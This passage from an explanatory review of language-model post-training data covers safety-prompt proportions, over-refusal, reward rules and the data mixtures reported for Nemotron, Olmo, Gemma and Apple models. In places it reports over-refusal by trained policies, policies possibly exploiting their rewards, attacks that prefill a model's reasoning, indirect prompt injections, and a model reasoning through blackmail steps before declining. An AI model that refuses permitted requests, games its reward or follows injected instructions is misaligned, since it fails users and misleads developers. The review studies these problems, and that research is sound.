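Mu and colleagues also varied the prompts while keeping the reward models and rules the same, so this experiment provides the most direct evidence on prompt proportions. They used a smaller policy than the one in the table, trained with about 0.5% as much compute, and reported the results as curves.

As the policy trained on more of the safety prompts, it became safer and refused slightly more harmless requests. The style of its refusals improved most. Raising the ratio of hard-refusal to normal-answer prompts produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, so the proportion matters even when the reward correctly penalises both kinds of mistake.

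Soft refusals were an exception to the trade-off. With the default mix, the policy responded to self-harm requests in a poor style. When the team increased these prompts from a quarter of the number of normal-answer prompts to about the same number, the style improved and the other safety measures did not get worse. Apparently, a category that requires its own kind of answer needs enough prompts of its own, and a single ratio of harmful to harmless prompts would not reveal a shortage of them.

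The same automatic grader provided the reward and, with a different scoring method, these test results. Its mistakes could therefore make the policy look better than it is. The grader agreed with the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, so this bias probably doesn't change the direction of the results.

Adding reward rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusals by 16%. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced over-refusals by 10% and also made the policy safer. A developer can thus use these rules to correct some faults in old labels without collecting new ones.

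In a further comparison, adding the ideal answers to SFT but leaving the rules out of RL made the policy only moderately safer. Using the rules in RL without those SFT examples made it safe, but it refused harmless requests more often. This fits the theoretical point that RL can only reinforce answers the SFT model already gives sometimes.

OpenAI's helpfulness-only policy became safer during reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's became more harmful. The difference in prompts may explain this. OpenAI's helpfulness-only prompts contained no unsafe requests, so the policy got no reward for complying with one, and Mu's team suspect that it became safer because the data encouraged politeness. Anthropic's policy was trained on hundreds of thousands of red-team prompts and rewarded for being helpful. The models and labels also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

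### Safety data in a 2025 pipeline

Developers have more recently mixed safety data into much larger training runs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active per token. For SFT, its developers took unsafe prompts from two public datasets on harmful content and two on jailbreaks, and balanced them with safe prompts. They used different refusal strategies for different risks and filtered the responses with a safety classifier.

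The reward model for RLHF had 235 billion parameters and was trained on HelpSteer3, part of the Chatbot Arena data and a synthetic set of safety comparisons. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then scores each from 1 to 5. The policy was trained on the same prompts, so the reward model didn't have to score answers to unfamiliar ones. The safety comparisons may also offset the tendency of Arena votes to make models less safe. But sharing prompts meant that the safety prompts and safety labels were added together, so their effects can't be separated in the results.

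The reward rule could encourage the policy to refuse harmless requests, a risk the developers don't discuss. They gave shorter answers a bonus because the policy's reasoning had grown too long. Among the 16 answers to a prompt, one with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer gained 1 point over one that was longest in both, before any further bonus for quality. Refusals are usually short, so if the reward model scores a refusal only slightly below a real answer, the length bonus could give the refusal the higher total reward.

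There is no sign that this happened. The bonus cut length by 30% without reducing accuracy, and a reward model this large may well give needless refusals such low scores that 1 point would not matter. But the main results, which cover knowledge, reasoning, tool use and chat, don't include any test of harmful requests or over-refusal. Reinforcement learning with verifiers also continued after RLHF, on tasks such as maths, coding and tool use. Developers who follow this order should measure refusals again after the final stage, because later training can weaken them.

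### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed the reward rule. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Kim and Kumar first tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely considered a harmful course of action in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that avoids every harmful interpretation can't tell whether an ambiguous request is innocent, so it refuses as a precaution. They therefore rewarded the model for exploring harmful reasoning on harmful prompts, as long as it then gave a safe answer.

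A moderation tool scores the harmfulness of the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ from 0 to 1. With $M$ as the highest score in any category of harm, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-M(y).$$

The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive for extreme content. On harmless prompts, the model instead received a helpfulness reward, the average of the scores from a reward model and a judge model.

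Simply adding the two rewards worked poorly in early runs. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. When Kim and Kumar skipped outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because it was easier for the model to make both parts safe. The final method applies the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

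They compared three reward rules with the same training prompts, starting model and scoring models.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Trade-off score |
|---|---|
| Answer safety only, applied to all tokens | 0.892 |
| Sum of both rewards, applied to all tokens | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own tokens | 0.930 |

The trade-off score combines $S$, the share of automated attacks that the model resisted, with $C$, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it didn't refuse:

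$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2+C^2}{2}}.$$

This way of combining the two measures is lenient, since a model that refuses everything scores 0.71 but would have an F1 score of zero. The formula also slightly favours uneven results. A model with 100% and 80% scores higher than one with 90% on both, and the gains of 0.02 to 0.04 are small enough for this to matter. Each score also comes from a single model, made by averaging the parameters of four training runs, so the spread between runs is unknown.

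Even so, this is the cleanest comparison of reward rules here, because the prompts and scoring models stayed the same. The effective mix of prompts may still have shifted, because the final method skips updates when all the answers to a harmful prompt earn the same safety reward. Harmful prompts therefore probably had less influence as the policy became safer, which could account for some of the improvement in over-refusal.

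The method also made the model more robust when an attacker wrote the beginning of its reasoning. On two sets of harmful prompts, its answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model trained on answer safety alone. The moderation tool that provided the training reward also produced these scores, so they may be too high for all the trained models.

An obvious drawback is that the model deliberately writes harmful reasoning, which Kim and Kumar acknowledge could be a risk. In one of their examples, it works through the steps of blackmailing someone before it declines. If users are shown the reasoning or can extract it, they get the content that the refusal is supposed to withhold. For a larger model with more dangerous knowledge, gaining a few points of compliance on borderline requests doesn't seem worth that risk.

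## What developers report about their own training data

Most of the experiments so far trained small models and changed one or two things at a time. Developers of large models change many things at once, and their technical reports describe the final recipe. These reports show that a recipe works at scale, but seldom show which part of it produced the result.

### Who writes the responses

In 2022, OpenAI's labelers wrote every response in InstructGPT's SFT data. Google DeepMind later fine-tuned its small open models on a mix of human-written and synthetic examples, but *Gemma* (2024) gives neither the number of examples nor the share of each kind. Apple also combined human demonstrations with synthetic data for its on-device and server models, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) doesn't give the share of each either.

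Open recipes published since late 2025 give far more detail, and models write nearly all the responses in them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI. Nvidia has documented its Nemotron 3 family in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026).

| Model | SFT examples | Who wrote the chat instructions | Who wrote the chat responses |
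|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 12,725 | Labelers and customers | Labelers |
| Gemma, 2024 | Not stated | People and models | People and models |
| Apple's models, 2025 | Not stated | People and models | People and models |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 2025 | 2.27 million | WildChat users, OpenAssistant volunteers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2025 | Over 18 million | LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat users | GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models |
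| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Over 8 million | Chatbot Arena and WildChat users | GLM-5 |

The figure for Ultra is the sum of its largest datasets, so the true total is higher.

For ordinary conversation, the open developers have settled on hybrid examples. This design did best in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, but it is also the cheapest available, since the chat logs are free and open models can answer the prompts in them. The developers don't report testing it against human-written responses of similar quality.

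Licences influence the mixture too. For Ultra, Nvidia's developers took a public set of more than 97,000 research transcripts and kept only the roughly 21,700 whose sources they could use commercially. Olmo's developers also dropped data with non-commercial or unclear licences. A dataset may therefore be missing from a recipe because of its licence, even if it worked well.

### How Gemma's developers chose their mixture

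Gemma's developers compared candidate data mixtures by training a model on each. Each model and a baseline model answered the same held-out prompts, and a larger model chose between their answers. Separate sets of prompts tested instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety.

This is a sensible way to search through many mixtures, but it has the weakness discussed earlier for AlpacaEval. If the judge gives higher scores to the kind of prose that models write, the search will tend to add synthetic data whether or not users would notice an improvement. Human raters compared the finished models and preferred the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B model in 61.2% of comparisons on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts, and in 63.5% on about 400 safety prompts, with ties counted as half. These results are reassuring about the final model, but they don't show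 whether a different ratio would have been better.

The developers report improving factuality without lowering other scores by training on examples that taught the model to cite the text in its prompt, to hedge, or to decline when it would otherwise make something up. They give no figures.

### The mixture in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, so each response in its SFT data contains a long chain of reasoning before the answer. These are the prompts for the 7-billion-parameter version, grouped by subject.

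| Prompts | Examples | Share | Main source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,835 | 42.2% | QwQ-32B |
| Coding | 669,354 | 29.5% | QwQ-32B |
| Precise instructions, such as word limits | 358,915 | 15.8% | QwQ-32B |
| Multilingual (Aya) | 98,597 | 4.3% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Chat (WildChat and OpenAssistant) | 89,854 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
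| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% | DeepSeek R1 |

Chatbot users and OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote 4.0% of the instructions, or 8.3% including Aya, which volunteers also wrote. People probably also wrote some of the maths and coding problems originally, which would make the real figure higher.

Counting examples also understates how much of the variety in the instructions comes from people. The developers repeated each problem from the main maths source 16 times with different responses, so its 753,000 examples contain about 47,000 problems. If they had repeated every problem in the four upsampled sets 16 times, the chat prompts would be about 9% of the distinct instructions, more than twice their share of examples.

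WildChat supplies 302,406 of the about 2.1 million SFT examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. That is 14%, compared with 3.7% for the reasoning model. WildChat also supplies about 20% of the Instruct model's DPO prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of pretraining data that reuses the Olmo recipe, reproduces these counts. The institute built both models at the same time from much the same sources, so the share of real users' requests depends heavily on what the model is for.

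#### Good responses that made the model worse

In a small experiment, Olmo's developers also continued SFT on the preferred answers from their DPO data, which Qwen3 32B had written. The model's average across ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score dropped on all ten, even though Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on them.

They then used the same answers as the preferred ones in DPO, with answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The average score rose to 72.9. Scores fell slightly on two of the ten benchmarks and by 4.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but the gains in maths and coding were large.

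The developers suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from. The teacher may also have been a poor fit for the student, as in Xu and Zhang's experiments. Either way, the teacher's own score was a poor predictor of the value of its responses. This ablation may be the most useful one in the report for choosing data, because it kept the preferred answers the same and changed only the training method.

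### How Nvidia updates its SFT data

The Nemotron reports describe four recipes within a year. Across them, Nvidia mostly keeps the prompts and replaces the responses when better teacher models appear. For Super, it regenerated the maths, coding, tool-use, multilingual and science data with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, but kept Nano's chat data. For Ultra, it generated several answers to each chat prompt with GLM-5 and used a reward model to select the best. For 3.5 Super, it regenerated the chat responses again with newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, and the maths and science data with Kimi K3. This practice is consistent with the large gains that Ma and colleagues got from new answers to old requests, but the Nemotron models also differ in size and pretraining, so their scores can't confirm that replacing the responses helps.

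Ultra, taught mainly by DeepSeek V4 Pro, hardly improved its reasoning scores after the first pass through the data, while 3.5 Super, taught by Kimi K3, kept improving over several passes. The developers think Kimi's reasoning is denser and takes a smaller student longer to absorb. But 3.5 Super also uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token as Ultra, and a smaller student might need more passes with any teacher.

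Nano's developers decided how much of each dataset to use by estimating how much a model needs to do its best on that dataset's task alone. They then repeated small datasets many times and large ones only a few. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can't detect interference between datasets, such as the drop in exam scores that Song and colleagues saw when they added general data.

#### What the filters remove

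Most of the filters target faults typical of model output. Nano's developers dropped repetitive reasoning, which they found to be a strong sign of a bad example. In audits, they also found that some teacher models wrote answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic views, and they removed responses that used phrases such as "our nation" or "our values" in that way. Gemma's developers removed responses in which a model gave the wrong name for itself, and Olmo's did the same before training the larger version.

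A keyword filter can catch only the most obvious cases of a teacher model's political slant. It would miss a response that leaves out an inconvenient fact or a summary that is subtly one-sided. A developer who relies on one or two teachers should probably have people read a sample of answers on sensitive subjects.

Olmo's developers also filtered for correctness. They kept responses to their new Python problems only if the code passed tests written by GPT-4.1, and responses to precise instructions only if a verifier confirmed that they met every constraint. For 3.5 Super, Nvidia removed reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens to focus on problems that need many steps. That filter could also remove concise solutions to hard problems, and the developers don't compare it with training on all lengths.

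#### Short answers in a mixture of long ones

Long reasoning can outweigh short answers in training. When Super's developers trained the model in a single stage, with the loss averaged over all tokens, it became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output.

The developers added a second stage that gave every conversation equal weight, whatever its length. This stage restored performance on short outputs while keeping the reasoning ability from the first stage. It also included longer documents, so the equal weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

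The same reasoning applies to refusals, which are usually short. In a mixture full of long mathematical reasoning, a developer who averages the loss over tokens may give refusals very little weight in each update, even if their share of the examples looks adequate.

### Safety data in the open recipes

Safety prompts make up 4.0% of the examples for Olmo 3 Think. That is close to the 5% or so that taught 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to refuse reliably in the experiments by Bianchi and Lu. Nvidia's Ultra has about 135,000 safety examples. Its maths, coding and hardware-design sets alone contain about 8.4 million, so safety would be under 1.6% of the examples if Nvidia used each example once. Safety's share of tokens is probably even lower for both models.

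These low shares don't mean that large models need less safety data in SFT. Later stages also train for safety, and Ultra's reinforcement learning includes safety tasks. The SFT data also contains far more safety examples than the 2,000 or fewer in Bianchi's experiments, and the number may matter more than the share, as Dong and colleagues found for other kinds of data.

The content of Nvidia's safety data has changed more than its share of the training data. For Super, the developers first decide what kind of answer each prompt should get, using its safety category and several small classifiers. The answer might offer a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or address only the harmless part of the request. A model then writes brief reasoning about why the prompt may be unsafe, followed by a response of the chosen kind. A final classifier removes unsafe responses. OpenAI's developers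 sorted prompts similarly for their rule-based rewards.

Super's developers also generated prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, which Nano's safety set didn't have. Xue's experiments suggest that such harmless prompts should help if they closely resemble the harmful ones. Nvidia doesn't report how refusals differed with and without them.

Super's safety prompts also include indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that someone has planted in text the model reads on a user's behalf, such as web pages or email. Chat logs contain few examples because the attacker isn't the user, so a developer has to write or generate them. For 3.5 Super, Nvidia added data on demographic bias and on information, with both harmless and harmful uses, about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar hazards.

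Ultra's developers translated the 45,000 English examples from Super into six languages. They translated each result back into English and discarded it if its meaning differed too much from the original, which removed 10% to 15% in each language. They kept about 15,000 per language. Translation teaches the model the same policy in every language, but the translated prompts contain only the harmful requests that English speakers thought of, and they may not sound like what people write. Apple's raters found translated test prompts unnatural, and the company had native speakers write new ones.

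#### A safety gain without new prompts

The Olmo report includes a large rise in safety scores that its text doesn't discuss. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 64.8 for safety after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning (RL). The developers then continued training on the same RL dataset to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which scored 83.6.

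They describe most scores outside maths, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged, apart from a 5-point drop on AlpacaEval. But the safety score rose 15 points, more than any other score except the one on IFBench, a second test of following precise instructions. We can't tell from the single safety score whether the model refused more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both.

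Whatever the reason, the same prompts produced very different safety results depending on how long training lasted. Anyone comparing two prompt mixtures after a short run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about safety. Olmo 3.1 also shows that one can infer little about a model's training data from its final score.

### How Apple chose its RLHF prompts

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it is likely to be least reliable where people disagree. Apple's developers found that human graders preferred different answers for about 20% to 30% of a sample of their data, close to the rate at which OpenAI's labelers disagreed for InstructGPT. The prompts graders disagreed on were usually subjective, difficult or unclear, and graders who couldn't agree on a preference also tended to have trouble rating how helpful the answers were.

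Apple used this to select text prompts for RLHF.

1. Train a separate reward model with extra outputs that estimate how consistent the preference signal is for a prompt. Apple calls this consistency cohesion, and measures it in two ways. One is whether people's choice between two answers matches the order implied by the model's predicted helpfulness ratings. The other is whether people's helpfulness ratings match those implied by the model's predicted rewards.
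2. Score the candidate prompts with this model.
3. Compare each prompt with others of similar meaning, and select those with the highest cohesion in their neighbourhood.

The third step probably matters a great deal. If Apple had kept the prompts with the highest scores overall, it would have filled the set with factual questions and lost most requests for stories or advice, because people agree less about those. Comparing each prompt with its neighbours keeps the clearest prompts of each type. Yu's group at Meta had the same problem when it filtered prompts by a single threshold, and solved it in much the same way.

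With the new prompts, Apple's model improved by 4% on Arena-Hard, 7% on AlpacaEval, 7% on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 5% on a set of maths problems. In human evaluations, overall satisfaction rose by 1.3% to 2.0%, depending on the language and region. The gain in human evaluations is small but more convincing, because no model judge was involved.

Apple compared the new prompt set with its previous version, which may also have differed in size and sources. A random sample of the same candidates would have been a better baseline. Apple doesn't report how many prompts it kept or the neighbourhood size it used, so other developers can copy the idea but not the exact method.

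The formula for a noisy reward gives some reason to expect a benefit, since disagreement between graders is one source of noise. But graders may also disagree about borderline safety requests, where developers most need the policy to learn careful judgement. Apple lists no improvements on safety tests. Developers who use this method should probably select safety prompts separately.

### Mixing RL prompts from many subjects

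Olmo's and Nvidia's developers both removed easy prompts before reinforcement learning, but they used different thresholds. For the smaller Olmo reasoning model, the developers had the starting model answer each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it got right at least six times. For Nano, Nvidia's developers removed only the prompts that their model always solved. They then drew each batch mainly from prompts near a target success rate, and steadily lowered that target during training. When they instead sampled prompts randomly, with the same share of each subject, the model learned mostly from easy tasks.

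The exact cutoff for filtering prompts may not matter much. Olmo's developers trained their SFT model on prompts filtered for that model and, separately, on prompts filtered for the stronger DPO model, and performance was about the same. Developers rarely report that a careful choice made no difference, but this result is consistent with the small gains from most online selection methods.

A mixture of subjects seems to matter more. When Olmo's developers trained only on precise instructions, the IFEval score rose but the AlpacaEval score fell. With the full mixture, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. Training rewards were lower with the mixture than with single subjects, but the test results were as good or better, so the single-subject policies may have been exploiting their rewards. Nano's developers also report that training on one kind of task often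 irreversibly damaged other abilities.

Both teams were limited by cost. Olmo's developers did short training runs on single datasets, chose the most promising datasets and gave each subject a roughly equal share, with slightly more maths and instruction following. They say they couldn't afford to test all the options, and they reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture for the much larger model. The final proportions are therefore a reasonable judgement based on a few trials and may not be optimal.

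#### Different teachers for different prompts

Nvidia found that a model learns each kind of task more slowly when the mixture includes more kinds, because each gets fewer prompts in a batch. Ultra's developers therefore trained more than ten specialist copies of the model, then used all of them to teach a single student model.

In this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt and the specialist for that subject grades every token. The grade for token $y_t$ is

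$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student and $c_t$ everything before the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the grade is about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the grade is about −2.30. The choice of prompts thus also decides which teacher shapes the model, and how often.

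For 3.5 Super, Nvidia used two stages with different shares of prompts.

| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with tools and code | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Human preferences (RLHF) | 20% | 30% |
| Images, with tools | 15% | 20% |
| Images, reasoning | – | 20% |
| Video | – | 20% |
| Copy of the starting model | 5% | 10% |

The developers changed the mixture between the two stages because some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while chat and vision improved slowly. The copy of the starting model has no effect as a teacher at first, but later moves the student back toward its original behavior on subjects where it has drifted. By my arithmetic, the two stages used about 56,000 prompts, far fewer than the SFT data. None of these specialists was trained mainly for safety, so refusals presumably depend on the preference teacher and the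 copy of the starting model. The developers don't report a run with one fixed mixture, which would have tested whether the two stages were necessary.

### Testing one dataset on a finished model

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training the finished model further on each of five datasets separately. The datasets came from Surge AI, a company that employs experts to build training tasks. Each run started from the same model and used reinforcement learning to train a small set of added parameters, without SFT or a KL penalty. The researchers point out that most published recipes train on mixtures and so can't show what one dataset adds.

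The software-engineering tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. In office work, the original model often acted before it had found the relevant information, and in 74.3% of tasks it never opened the inbox or the messaging app. Training on long tasks with tools reduced that share to 41.2%.

These runs come much closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison between two released models does. But they measure what a dataset adds at the end of training, which could differ from what it would add as part of a larger mixture. To find out whether the experts' work made the difference, someone would also have to run the same training on synthetic tasks of similar difficulty.

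### Where people still do the work

When models write the responses, people still supply much of the input. Chatbot users write the conversational requests, and programmers write the GitHub issues that Nvidia turns into coding tasks. Data vendors helped Nvidia find search questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, which a model would have trouble inventing and checking by itself.

Super's developers began with 565 questions about company filings that financial experts had written. They applied the questions to companies in the S&P 500 over several years, had a model rephrase them, and ended up with 366,243 examples with answers, or about 650 for each original question. This dataset would usually be counted as almost entirely synthetic, but the experts determined what it covers. It also has the same gaps as their questions, because rephrasing can't add a kind of analysis that none of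 the original 565 covered.

Preference labels also remain partly human, as in the data for Nano's reward model, and Nvidia collected new preference data for 3.5 Super. The reward models then select SFT responses and score RL answers, so a few human judgements, including any mistakes in them, influence a very large number of synthetic examples.

People also correct and check training data. Apple's annotators give a model a task with tools, watch what it does, fix the step where it went wrong and let it continue from there, so the model writes most of the resulting training example. Ultra's developers inspected the best and worst translations of their safety data by hand to see whether the automatic filter worked, and used human-defined rubrics to judge examples of hardware design.

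The share of responses written by humans is therefore a poor measure of how much a recipe depends on people. None of these reports shows that the synthetic part of a recipe works on its own, without good requests, preference labels or anyone to check the output.
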